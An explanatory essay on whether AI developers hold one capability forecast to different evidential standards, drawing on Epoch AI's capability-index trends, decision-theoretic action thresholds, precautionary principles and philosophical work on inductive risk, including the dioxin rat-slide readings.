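# When AI developers hold the same capability forecast to different standards of evidence

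## One forecast and several decisions

AI developers regularly make capability forecasts, which are claims about what AI systems will be able to do by some date, usually extrapolated from past test results. Developers use these forecasts to plan research and buy computing equipment. They also argue about them with governments, which must decide whether to regulate AI before its more dangerous abilities arrive or wait for firmer evidence.

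A dispute can start when a developer treats a forecast as strong enough to justify an investment but too weak to justify a law or a safety measure. The developer may be using two evidential standards. An evidential standard is how strong the evidence must be before someone accepts a claim or acts on it. Using two is not wrong in itself, because people sensibly ask for more evidence when a mistake would be more serious. The difference is a double standard only if the seriousness of mistakes, weighed the same way in each decision, doesn't explain it.

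Forecasters at a hypothetical company see a 30 percent chance that AI systems will do most AI research (designing and testing better AI systems) within two years. The board finds this convincing enough to sign a ten-year lease on computing capacity, since automated researchers would need a lot of it. In the same month, a legislature considers a bill requiring developers to report how much of their research AI already does. The company's witness tells the committee that the evidence for automated research is too weak to support such a rule.

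It could be reasonable to hold both positions. If automated research never came, the company could perhaps rent out the capacity or use it to serve ordinary customers, so a false alarm (acting on a forecast that turns out wrong) would cost it little. A miss (failing to act on a forecast that turns out right) would leave it without machines that its rivals had already reserved. The bill might be so badly drafted that companies would have to disclose trade secrets, and it might be hard to repeal.

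The same two statements look much worse if the details are different. If the report is a two-page form, and the lease would bankrupt the company should the forecast prove wrong, the company has risked its survival on a forecast it considers too weak to justify filling out the form. The statements look even worse if the witness, pressed for a number, says 5 percent.

### How a trend becomes a forecast

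A figure like the company's 30 percent normally starts from a measured trend. Many people now use the trend in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of AI progress from the research organisation Epoch AI.

The index exists because a single benchmark, a fixed set of test questions or tasks, makes a poor ruler over several years. Weak models all score near zero on a hard benchmark and strong models all score near 100 percent on an easy one, so at both ends the differences between models vanish. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, worked out a way around this, with funding from the developer Google DeepMind. They gave each model $m$ a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$, and assumed that

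$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent, and the slope sets how quickly scores climb around that point. A computer then searches for the values that best reproduce the known scores, of which the paper had 1,324, from 179 models and 38 benchmarks. Two models need not have taken the same test, so long as other models connect the tests. Dates play no part in the calculation. If the resulting capabilities rise steadily over time, that is a finding about the models and not something the method put there.

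The scale is arbitrary. Epoch's public version sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. To estimate a trend, Epoch fits a straight line to the scores of models that set a record when they were released. It fits a separate line for reasoning models, which OpenAI introduced in September 2024 and which work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. The line for reasoning models rises by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for other models. It is based on 13 record-setting models, from OpenAI's o1-mini at about 137 to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, at about 162.

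Everything past that last model is forecast. The extended line reaches 168 on 12 November 2026, and Epoch's 90 percent range for a new record model on that date is about 164.5 to 174. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) is dated 9 November, so the forecast can already be compared with a result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, noted ten days after the release that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had matched Fable 5.2 on the index. The record is now 174, according to Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data. That is six points above the line and at the top of the range. At 14 points a year, the line would not have reached 174 until about April 2027.

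Two models at the edge of a 90 percent range do not refute a trend, but they show how wide the range is. Epoch computed the range by refitting the line 500 times to resampled scores and adding the usual scatter of models around the line. This method accounts for uncertainty about where the line lies, but it assumes that the trend is straight.

That possibility remains open. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares eight curves on four measures of capability. The curves include a single straight line, a pair of lines that separates reasoning models from the rest, an exponential, and a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch fitted each curve to the earlier data and checked it against the later data, mainly over six months and never over more than twelve. The pair of lines did best on three of the measures, but several curves that bend upwards also did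 well, and Epoch concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate. Curves that nearly agree after six months can be far apart after two years, which is how far ahead the invented company is looking.

Extending a trend assumes that whatever has raised capability so far will keep raising it at the same rate. Ho and colleagues call their own extrapolation naive because growth in computing power could slow, or AI systems could begin to speed up the research that improves them. They also tested the method on past data. Extending the trend from the start of September 2024 would have slightly underestimated capability over the following year, because reasoning models were about to arrive. They deliberately chose that date as close to a worst case, so the modest error is somewhat reassuring, although the test covered only one year.

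The choice of starting point has little effect on the forecast, provided the forecaster allows for a change of pace. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI put the change in April 2024 and found a rate of about 15 points a year after it, which shifts the forecast by only two points over two years. A forecaster who ignored reasoning models and extended the trend of earlier models to November 2026 would have done far worse, with a forecast near 146.

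The largest step is from the index to an event in the world, since no score on the index means "AI does most AI research". Ho and colleagues offer one way to convert scores into the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a person. Index scores and task lengths track each other fairly closely in their data ($R^2 = 0.85$, where 1 would be a perfect fit). They extrapolate to tasks of 17 weeks by October 2028, with a 95 percent interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. Even if the 17-week figure were exact, someone would still have to judge whether systems that can finish such tasks would take over most of a laboratory's research.

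Faster progress on benchmarks may not carry over fully to office work. The three measures on which Epoch found faster progress lean towards mathematics and programming, where developers can train models intensively because a computer can check the answers. The fourth, a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no speed-up, although it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results as they would a colleague's. The best two models averaged 65 percent. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in a later round met the standard for an employee, including the two in the title, which are at the top of Epoch's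 index and well ahead of trend.

This evidence comes from a single workplace and concerns the present level of AI, so it does not show that progress will stop. Ho had earlier tried to hand over his own job to the models and saw them fail every task, yet he still forecast that they would succeed at some of those tasks by the end of the decade. The evidence does show that the company's 30 percent cannot come from the index alone. That figure is a judgement based on a measured trend and several assumptions linking the trend to the event.

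### Where developers use forecasts

Developers use such judgements in four settings. The most routine is research planning, where they decide which projects to staff and how much computing capacity to order before anyone knows whether the models will need it.

Another decision is about safety. A safety framework is a developer's published set of rules linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. When a company applies its framework, measurements of the finished model matter most, but the company also needs to forecast what its next models will be able to do, because safeguards take time to build. It publishes the outcome in a system card, its report on a model's tests and safeguards. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews, part by part, the card for Fable 5.2 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.2. The card covers cybersecurity, an assessment by the outside evaluator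 METR, and tests under Anthropic's framework, including tests for biological threats.

When a developer presents a forecast in policy advocacy or in statements to investors, someone else makes the decision. Lawmakers decide how to vote on a bill, and investors decide whether to buy shares. The developer has an interest in both decisions, and it usually knows more than its audience about its unreleased models.

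People in these settings can use different parts of one forecast without contradicting each other. Epoch's projection for November 2026 had a central figure of 168 and a range that went up to 174. A purchasing manager might sensibly have planned around 168. A safety team that had to have protections ready before a dangerous model arrived had better reason to plan for 174, and would have turned out to be right. The safety team would have seemed to expect much faster progress than the purchasing manager, even though both were using the same projection.

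### Event, probability and standard

When a developer makes two statements that seem to conflict, it may be describing different events, giving the same event different probabilities, or requiring different probabilities before it acts. Only the third means that it is applying different standards of evidence.

The invented company's board relied on a forecast that AI would do *most* AI research, but the witness may have been thinking of AI doing *all* of it, with no people involved. AI cannot do all the research without doing most of it, so the witness's event can be no more likely than the board's, and a lower number from the witness would not by itself show disagreement. Forecasts with different dates, such as "within two years" and "some day", also describe different events. A forecast also differs from a goal, since a company may aim for something that it thinks will probably not happen.

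Now suppose the event is the same, but the company tells the board 30 percent and the committee 5 percent. It has given two probabilities for one event, rather than applying a stricter standard to the law. There may be an innocent explanation, such as new test results between the two meetings, or a policy office that disagrees with the forecasters and has never discussed the forecast with them. Without one, the company has given somebody a number it does not believe. That would be a serious failure of candour or coordination, and no argument about the costs of regulation would excuse it.

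The remaining possibility is that the company gives the same event a 30 percent chance on both occasions, and only its standards differ. It would have signed the lease at anything above 20 percent, but it thinks a legislature should wait until the forecast reaches 60 percent.

The witness might object that "too thin" referred to the quality of the evidence, not the number. A 30 percent chance of flooding based on a century of river records is better supported than a 30 percent chance based on 13 models and a chain of assumptions, and it is reasonable to want stronger evidence before passing a law. But the board relied on the same 13 models when it signed its lease, so requiring stronger evidence for the law still holds the forecast to a different standard.

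Public statements rarely contain enough information to tell these cases apart. A speaker who says "the evidence is too thin" might give the event a 5 percent probability and be willing to act at 20 percent, or might give it 30 percent and act only at 60. A critic who infers a double standard from the lease and the testimony alone has not checked whether both concern the same event and rest on the same probability. A defender who replies that laws and leases are different still has to explain why their thresholds should differ by as much as 20 and 60 percent. The answer depends on how much harm a false alarm and a miss would do in each decision.

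## How the costs of error set the confidence an action needs

The hypothetical company would sign its lease at any probability above 20 percent, but it wants a legislature to wait until the probability reaches 60 percent. Whether those figures are reasonable depends on the losses that a false alarm and a miss would cause in each decision. In decision theory, these losses determine the action threshold, the probability above which acting has a lower expected loss than not acting.

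### Deriving the threshold

Let $p$ be the probability that the forecast comes true, $F$ the cost of a false alarm and $M$ the cost of a miss. Both costs are comparisons. $F$ is how much worse off people are for having acted if the forecast turns out wrong, and $M$ is how much worse off they are for not having acted if it turns out right. Someone who acts therefore risks only a false alarm, at an expected cost of $(1-p)F$. Someone who doesn't act risks only a miss, at an expected cost of $pM$. Acting is the better choice when

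$$pM > (1-p)F$$

Adding $pF$ to both sides gives $p(F+M) > F$, and dividing by $F+M$ gives the threshold:

$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If the costs are equal, the threshold is 50 percent. If a miss costs four times as much as a false alarm, it falls to 20 percent, the company's figure for the lease. If a false alarm costs one and a half times as much as a miss, it rises to 60 percent, the company's figure for the law.

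Medicine has the same formula, because doctors often have to choose a treatment before they know what is wrong. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) traces it to the physicians Pauker and Kassirer, who compared the benefit of treating a sick patient with the harm of treating a healthy one. Doctors have not widely adopted the formula, but it explains why a doctor can reasonably prescribe antibiotics on a suspicion much too weak to justify surgery.

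### Three policies and one forecast

Suppose the legislature accepts the company's 30 percent estimate and considers a reporting rule, mandatory testing of models before release, and a pause in development. The costs below are invented, but all use the same units.

| Policy | False alarm | Miss | Threshold | Expected cost of acting | Expected cost of not acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting rule | 1 | 20 | 4.8% | 0.7 | 6 |
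| Pre-release testing | 10 | 30 | 25% | 7 | 9 |
| Pause | 60 | 40 | 60% | 42 | 12 |

Thirty percent confidence in the forecast is enough to justify the reporting rule and the testing requirement, but not the pause. A developer or a safety campaigner can therefore consistently support reporting and testing while calling the evidence too weak for a pause.

The cost of a miss, $M$, differs between policies even when the forecast is the same, because it is the harm the policy would have prevented minus the policy's own cost. If a pause would prevent 100 units of harm and costs 60 whether or not the forecast comes true, $M$ is 40. Testing would prevent 40 units at a cost of 10, so its $M$ is 30, and reporting would prevent 21 at a cost of 1, so its $M$ is 20. When a policy costs the same either way, its threshold is its cost divided by the harm it would prevent.

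A policy's effectiveness therefore matters as much as the danger. If the tests would prevent 20 units of harm instead of 40, the threshold for requiring them would double to 50 percent. Someone could accept the forecast, fear the result and still oppose testing because they doubt the tests work.

The testing requirement passes only narrowly at 30 percent. It would fail if a false alarm cost 13 units instead of 10, whereas the reporting rule would still pass if its false-alarm cost rose from 1 unit to 8. Real reporting rules also have costs. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites an estimate that mandatory reporting of cyber incidents, run by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, will cost billions of dollars over ten years, though it concludes that the benefits are probably far greater.

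Whether the evidence is strong enough "to regulate AI" therefore also depends on the regulation. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, argues that each intervention has its own costs of error and that governments should compare interventions with one another. Passing the threshold shows only that a policy is better than doing nothing. On the figures above, reporting saves 5.3 units on average and testing saves 2, so a legislature with time for only one bill should choose reporting.

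### Private and social costs

The table includes everyone's costs, but a company deciding for itself may count only its own. Suppose the company would bear 8 of the 10 units from needless testing, through delayed releases and extra staff, but only 3 of the 30 units from a miss, because most of the harm would fall on other people. Its private threshold is then 8/11, or 73 percent, while society's is 25 percent. At a forecast of 30 percent, the company would not test voluntarily, although testing would leave society better off.

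In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model the regulation of a firm that may bear less of the harm than society does or collect more of the gains. Private and social incentives can differ even when the decision-maker's own life is at risk. According to *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, selfish actors who value their survival should accept bigger gambles with advanced AI than would be rational for humanity as a whole.

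A company that leases too few machines could lose its customers to a rival. That would be a disaster for the company but a much smaller loss for society, since the customers would still get their service. The company's confidence threshold may therefore be lower than society's for the lease and higher for the testing rule.

A company can reasonably use its own costs to decide on a lease, but lawmakers need to know the costs to society. A witness who tells them that a 30 percent chance is too low to act on may be using the company's threshold. The company's costs would then explain why it applied different standards to the lease and the testimony, but the witness would be giving bad advice unless the committee knew that the threshold reflected those costs.

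Officials can also misjudge the costs. They may expect more blame for a disaster than for benefits that never arrive. *Dark Speculation* (2025) suggests that a regulator might greatly overestimate how likely or how severe a catastrophe is. If the regulator put the cost of a miss at 300 units when it was really 30, the threshold for testing would fall from 25 percent to about 3 percent.

### Waiting for more evidence

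The formula assumes that the legislature must act now or never, but usually it can also wait. Suppose new evidence will settle the question in a year, and delaying testing until then would lose 6 of the 30 units of benefit if the forecast is right. The expected loss from waiting is 0.3 × 6, or 1.8 units, and waiting avoids an expected loss from a false alarm of 0.7 × 10, or 7 units. The legislature should wait, even though the forecast's 30 percent probability is above the 25 percent threshold.

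If $D$ is the cost of delay when the forecast is right, acting now is better than waiting only when

$$p > \frac{F}{F+D}$$

In this example the threshold is 10/16, or 62.5 percent. The company's witness could defend a figure of 60 percent on these grounds without claiming that a needless law would be worse than a miss.

That defence holds only if the evidence will arrive and the legislature will act on it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how businesses adopt AI, repeats a warning from earlier research that a sequence of decisions contains a real option only if the later choice is meaningful. Waiting therefore has the same effect as rejecting the bill if nobody will reintroduce it next year.

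The defence also depends on a slow trend. If AI could be doing most AI research before the legislature returns to the subject, delay would lose nearly all the benefit of testing, $D$ would be close to 30, and the threshold would return to near 25 percent. The current record on Epoch's index came about five months ahead of the trend line, and anyone who had planned to gather evidence in those months would have lost them. Climate economists face a similar trade-off. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) presents models in which waiting can be best when learning is fast and the climate changes slowly, while slow learning and a risk of sudden tipping points favour early action.

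The cost of delay is often hard to estimate. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, points out that regulators are most tempted to wait when they lack information, but without that information they can't calculate what waiting will cost.

*The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) sets two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. Doctors withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat immediately above the upper one, and order a test in between. Kaivanto proposes a similar middle zone for AI, in which regulators allow limited trials and monitor them. The zone disappears if the available science cannot distinguish safe systems from dangerous ones, because regulators would then learn nothing from monitoring the trials.

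A reporting rule is partly a test of this kind, because it would show the legislature how much research AI is already doing. That would improve the forecast for every later decision, so the rule is more valuable than the table suggests.

### Reversible actions and partial measures

A legislature could also pass the testing requirement now and repeal it after a year if the alarm proved false, which might cut the cost of a false alarm from 10 units to 2. With the cost of delay still at 6, the threshold for acting immediately would fall from 62.5 percent to 25 percent, and the legislature should act. An expiry date can therefore justify passing a law on weaker evidence, as long as the law does expire.

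Keeping a choice open has extra value, called option value, when the person deciding expects to learn more. The economists Arrow and Fisher described this principle in 1974, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* illustrates it with a rainforest. Cutting the forest down is irreversible, but someone who leaves it standing can still cut it down next year, when they may know more about its value. Inaction can also be irreversible. If a country doesn't reduce its emissions today, the extra greenhouse gases can stay in the atmosphere for a century or more.

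Releasing an AI model and pausing development can both have irreversible effects. A developer cannot recall a model once other people have copies of it, and a country that pauses may lose its lead and never regain it. Option value favours whichever choice is easier to undo, and which choice that is depends on the policy.

Partial measures can preserve some of this value. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a firm can expand a technology but never shrink it. The firm can learn about the dangers by expanding, which risks spreading them irreversibly, or by waiting, which delays the benefits. They prove that the best protection against the worst case is a speed limit on expansion that the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. The result holds for a wide range of assumptions about what the firm knows and wants, but the regulator still needs its own estimate of the harms and benefits to set the limit.

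The losses from a pause depend on its design. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a laboratory that devotes all its computing power to safety research before carrying out the development it postponed. Its computing power doubles every six months, so after a year's delay its original development schedule takes an eighth of its capacity instead of half, leaving the rest for safety. In Gan's scenario, a policy of this kind reduces the risk of catastrophe from 75 percent to 8 percent. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years, including everything they would have received in the first two years.

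These figures are only illustrative. The 75 percent is a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how much protection safety research provides. Gan also measures lost services and catastrophe risk in separate units, so to get an action threshold from the model, someone would have to decide how much service is worth giving up for each percentage point of risk.

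### When the probability itself is uncertain

If the legislature must decide now or never, it makes no difference that the evidence for the 30 percent figure is weak. Suppose the forecasters think the true figure is equally likely to be 10 or 50 percent. The average is 30, so the expected costs are the same as if they were sure of 30. The weakness of the evidence does matter if the legislature can wait, because a shaky estimate could change more when new evidence arrives.

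Forecasters may know only that the probability lies between 10 and 50 percent, with no idea how likely any value in that range is. Sunstein calls this bounded uncertainty. They can still conclude that the reporting rule passes and the pause fails, because those results hold across the whole range. Only the testing requirement, with its threshold of 25 percent, depends on where in the range the true probability lies. Sunstein recommends similar reasoning for benefits. If a cybersecurity rule costs \$100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between \$150 million and \$5 billion, the government should adopt it without waiting for a better estimate.

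The hardest case is when nobody can give even a useful range of probabilities. Sunstein doubts that anyone has a sound basis for putting a number on the chance that AI will cause horrific harm within 50 years, though he thinks regulators rarely face uncertainty this complete. For such cases, some philosophers and lawyers recommend the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A Lawfare article uses this rule to argue for regulating AI before anyone can quantify the costs and benefits.

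Following maximin can be silly, since it can mean giving up an enormous possible gain to avoid a slightly worse worst case. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limits it to cases where reliable probabilities are unavailable, the worst outcomes are unacceptable but realistic, and people care little about the gains they would give up. Sunstein objects that the last condition rarely holds in real disputes, and that eliminating the worst cases from AI would sacrifice extraordinary gains in health, safety and wealth. Gardiner's conditions give much stronger support to a reporting rule that sacrifices little than to a pause.

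### Precaution on both sides

Maximin is one interpretation of the precautionary principle, the idea that people should guard against serious harm before they have proof of it. The best-known version comes from the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, in which governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Although the Rio version doesn't replace the formula, it rules out demanding near-certainty before acting, which would make sense only if a false alarm were far worse than a miss.

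Critics call this version trivial because nobody admits to demanding certainty. But people have often cited a lack of proof to argue against regulation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of asbestos, where proof of the link to lung disease often came too late to prevent severe harm.

Stricter versions abandon the formula. Kaivanto quotes one that would forbid a risky activity until science shows that the damage *will not* occur. This sets the threshold for a ban at zero, as if the cost of a miss were infinite. He finds the opposite extreme in a report from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, which argues that speculative concerns should not hold back the concrete benefits of AI. Taken literally, that treats the cost of a false alarm as infinite, and no forecast could change the mind of someone who held either position.

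Sunstein (2003) objects in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that strong precaution forbids everything, because regulation and inaction both create risks. Defenders reply that the principle applies only to grave dangers and that the dangers of regulation and inaction are seldom equal. This reply is convincing when the precaution is a warning label, but less so when it is a long pause in AI development, where supporters and opponents each believe that the other side's policy would lead to deaths.

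Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the case for delay in Axios' *First look* (2026), saying that it would give society more time to prepare for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, counts the people who would die in the meantime. About 170,000 people die every day, and he argues that superintelligence might cure disease and ageing. If it raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, then launching it at once would lengthen the average life compared with never launching it, so long as the chance $x$ of killing everyone satisfied

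$$(1-x) \times 1400 > 40$$

which holds for any risk below about 97 percent.

This cut-off depends heavily on the assumed benefit. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, the same calculation would give a cut-off of 33 percent. Bostrom also counts only people alive now. Anyone who gives weight to future generations will accept much less risk, and Bostrom found in earlier work that even very long delays could be worthwhile on that view. When he allows the launch date to vary, the best choice in his model is often to wait for safety research, usually for less than ten years. Bostrom and Kokotajlo could agree on every probability and still disagree about a pause if they counted different people or expected different benefits.

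Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, extends a proof by the philosopher Martin Peterson that a strict rule of always choosing the option with the lowest chance of catastrophe conflicts with ordinary good sense. If two plans have the same chance of catastrophe, the rule treats them as equally good, even when one is plainly preferable because it is more likely to bring large benefits if catastrophe doesn't happen. A defender could use the benefits to break ties, but Stewart shows that the rule leads to contradictions even without its clause about ties.

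### Keeping the probability separate

In all these calculations, the costs change the threshold but not $p$. Djulbegovic and colleagues emphasise that the formula works only if the probability and the costs are independent. There is a separate dispute about whether scientists may consider such costs when deciding which claims to accept, but nobody using the formula may change $p$ because they dislike the result.

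Some supporters of precaution have come close to recommending that people discount evidence on one side. The philosopher Hans Jonas, for example, proposed giving pessimistic forecasts more weight than optimistic ones. His critics reply that this will eventually distort people's picture of the world. It also counts the same concern twice, because the greater harm of missing a real danger has already lowered the confidence needed to act.

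Doubts can also be counted twice. Suppose automated research has a one-in-ten chance of causing 200 units of preventable harm. The expected harm is 20 units, which already accounts for the nine-in-ten chance that no such harm occurs. If someone uses that figure and also cuts the capability forecast from 30 percent to 3 because they think a disaster is unlikely, they apply the same discount twice.

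A campaigner who wants a pause must therefore not raise the forecast to 65 percent to pass the 60 percent threshold. The campaigner could argue instead that a miss would cost more than 140 units, which would justify a pause at 30 percent. A company that dislikes the reporting rule could try to show that a false alarm would cost about 9 units instead of 1. Others can check and dispute these claims. If the company instead lowers its forecast to 4 percent, it needs new evidence and has to give its board the same figure. That figure is below the company's own 20 percent threshold for signing the lease, so it would mean the company should not have signed.

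## Whether values may set standards of evidence

The consequences of error can make it reasonable to act on a 30 percent forecast in one decision and not in another. But the hypothetical company's witness told the committee that the evidence for automated research was too weak, which sounds like a judgement about the evidence itself. Philosophers have argued since the mid-twentieth century over whether the harm a mistake would do may influence how much evidence a scientist demands before accepting a claim. They use Carl Hempel's term, inductive risk, for the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence.

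If a company may consider the harm an error would cause when deciding how much evidence a forecast needs, it can demand stronger evidence at a hearing than in its boardroom and describe this as normal scientific practice. If it may not, it must give both audiences the same assessment of the evidence, and only its recommendations can differ.

### Rudner's argument

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists make moral judgements as part of doing science itself. Other writers had pointed out that scientists choose which problems to study and have prejudices like anyone else. Rudner found this unconvincing, because a defender of value-free science could reply that scientists choose a problem before the research begins, and that good scientists try to keep their prejudices out of it.

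His own argument starts from the premise that scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their job. His second premise is that evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must have decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad, morally, a mistake would be. He concludes that scientists make moral judgements as part of their job.

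A scientist should demand very strong evidence before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, because a mistake could kill people. Much weaker evidence is enough to accept that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles has no defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had been that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had consciously set themselves a standard at all.

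Statistical tests make the choice explicit. A researcher who tests at the 5 percent level accepts that the test will report an effect in 5 percent of cases where none exists. A stricter level produces fewer false alarms but, with the same data, more missed effects. The researcher cannot determine from the data which level to use.

The argument applies to denials as well as predictions. A 30 percent forecast is too weak for the company to announce that AI will do most AI research within two years. But it leaves only 70 percent confidence that AI won't, and on Rudner's account that is also too little to accept the claim if lawmakers will rely on it to do without safeguards. The witness can say that nobody has established the forecast, but that doesn't entitle the committee to assume it is false.

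### Reporting probabilities instead

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) rejected the premise that scientists accept hypotheses. He suggested that their job is to assign probabilities and that whoever has to act should weigh the consequences. Someone deciding whether to skate on a frozen lake doesn't have to accept that the ice is thick enough. If they think it is four times as likely to hold as to break, and would enjoy skating as much as they would dislike a soaking, they should skate.

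His main reason was that the seriousness of an error about a hypothesis depends on the decision it is used for. Suppose a laboratory tests a sample from a batch of polio vaccine and finds no active virus. The hypothesis that the whole batch is safe does not specify who will receive it, and the evidence might be good enough for inoculating pet monkeys but not children. The problem is greater for a scientific law, because people use it in countless decisions where errors have different consequences.

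A board, a legislature and a safety team may all use the same capability forecast, just as different people may use the same scientific law. On Jeffrey's view, the company's forecasters should report only the 30 percent probability to everyone. The witness's 60 percent threshold is a policy recommendation, and the lawmakers are free to replace it with their own.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 30 percent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 30 percent, and must have decided that the evidence for that number was good enough. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) develop the point in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*. Analysts have to choose which data to trust, how many models to try and when to stop. Each choice means weighing the risk of saying something false against the risk of saying too little, and no formula determines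 the right balance. Epoch faced such choices when it compared eight possible curves for AI progress.

Jeffrey answered that having a degree of confidence is different from accepting a statement about it. A skater can be 80 percent confident that the ice will hold without accepting any statement about that probability. Critics suspect that this leads to an endless regress, in which each probability needs another to support it. In 2021 the philosopher Tobias Henschen defended Jeffrey, but claimed only that nobody had refuted him. *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?* (Uygun Tunç and Tunç, 2025) lists Henschen among the critics of the inductive-risk argument.

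The regress can be short in a laboratory. A toxicologist might estimate the probability that a chemical causes tumours, then the probability that the statistical assumptions hold, and then the probability that someone misread the slides. If the rate of misreading is unknown, the toxicologist can set limits on it by counting every doubtful slide first as a tumour and then as healthy tissue.

This defence works less well for capability forecasts. Nobody can list every uncertainty in the step from a score on Epoch's index to "AI does most AI research". Forecasters can report a range, such as 10 to 50 percent, but they have to decide which extreme assumptions to include. Reporting probabilities still leaves some room for values, though much less than announcing a verdict does.

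### Believing and acting

Isaac Levi, another philosopher, agreed that scientists accept hypotheses but distinguished believing a claim from acting on it. People can evacuate a building without believing that it is on fire. He argued that moral consequences matter when deciding whether to evacuate, but that a scientist deciding what to believe should follow the same rules of inference as everyone else. Scientists may be more or less cautious, so long as their caution doesn't depend on which answer they would prefer. If a test finds no effect, they can suspend judgement instead of concluding that there is none.

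Levi's distinction between believing a claim and acting on it helps the company explain its lease. Signing the lease doesn't show that the board believed automated research was coming, any more than buying fire insurance shows that a homeowner expects a fire. But the distinction also makes it harder for the witness to defend calling the forecast "too weak". If the witness means too weak to believe, that was also true when the board signed the lease, and the board acted anyway. If the witness means too weak to act on, the witness has to explain how much harm a false alarm and a miss would each do.

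Douglas objects in *Values in Science* that scientists' statements are actions with consequences. People generally believe what scientists tell them about their own subject, and they should. Scientists therefore have the same duty as anyone else to avoid recklessness and negligence, which includes considering what will happen if they are wrong. High-energy physicists can insist on extremely strong evidence because little harm results if they withhold a claim. A doctor studying a deadly disease with no existing treatment may reasonably recommend a new treatment on weaker evidence.

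This objection is especially strong against a company that advises a government. The company's witness knows that the committee will use the testimony to decide how to vote, so the witness can't claim to have been expressing a private belief. The objection is weaker as an argument about belief itself, because a scientist could consider the consequences when deciding how to word a warning without letting them affect how likely the danger seems.

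### Three readings of the same slides

Much of the later debate concerns choices that scientists make long before they announce a conclusion. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) examines research on dioxin, a toxic industrial pollutant. In a study published in 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin for two years and then examined their organs for tumours. Regulators relied heavily on this study when setting limits for dioxin in the environment.

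Pathologists have examined the slides of the female rats' livers at least three times: Dow's team for the original study, Robert Squire in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and a panel of seven pathologists in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. Nobody repeated the experiment. The table shows how many livers the pathologists examined each time and how many they classified as having tumours.

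| Daily dose (nanograms per kg of body weight) | 1978 | 1980 | 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 86 | 16 of 86 | 2 of 86 |
| 1 | 3 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| 10 | 20 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| 100 | 34 of 50 | 33 of 47 | 18 of 50 |

All three readings gave evidence that dioxin was dangerous, since each found significantly more tumours at the two higher doses than in the untreated rats. But they differed on how large the danger appeared. At the middle dose, the tumour rate exceeded the rate in untreated rats by about 30 percentage points in the first reading, 35 in the second and 16 in the third. After the third reading, Maine relaxed its dioxin rules.

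The 1990 panel used a newer classification system meant to make such judgements clearer. Its members still disagreed and had to vote, and four votes out of seven counted as a consensus. A pathologist who called every doubtful growth harmless would have produced few false alarms but missed more cancers, and might have left the public underprotected. One who called them all cancerous would have missed few cancers but produced more false alarms, and might have harmed industry. Douglas concludes that pathologists facing doubtful cases have to consider which mistake would be worse.

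An obvious remedy is to hide each rat's dose from the pathologists, so that they can't tell which way an error would push the result. Douglas supports this precaution in general, but it could not fully work here because dioxin had visibly poisoned many livers at the two higher doses. Most of the doubtful growths were in those groups, so a pathologist looking at such a growth could guess that the rat had received a large dose.

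The same data also supported two views about safe exposure. Some toxicologists thought that liver poisoning had caused the tumours, so doses too small to poison the liver would be safe. Others replied that a group of 50 rats is too small to reveal an increase of one tumour per hundred animals, which would matter greatly in a population of millions. Countries that assumed a safe dose allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that did not.

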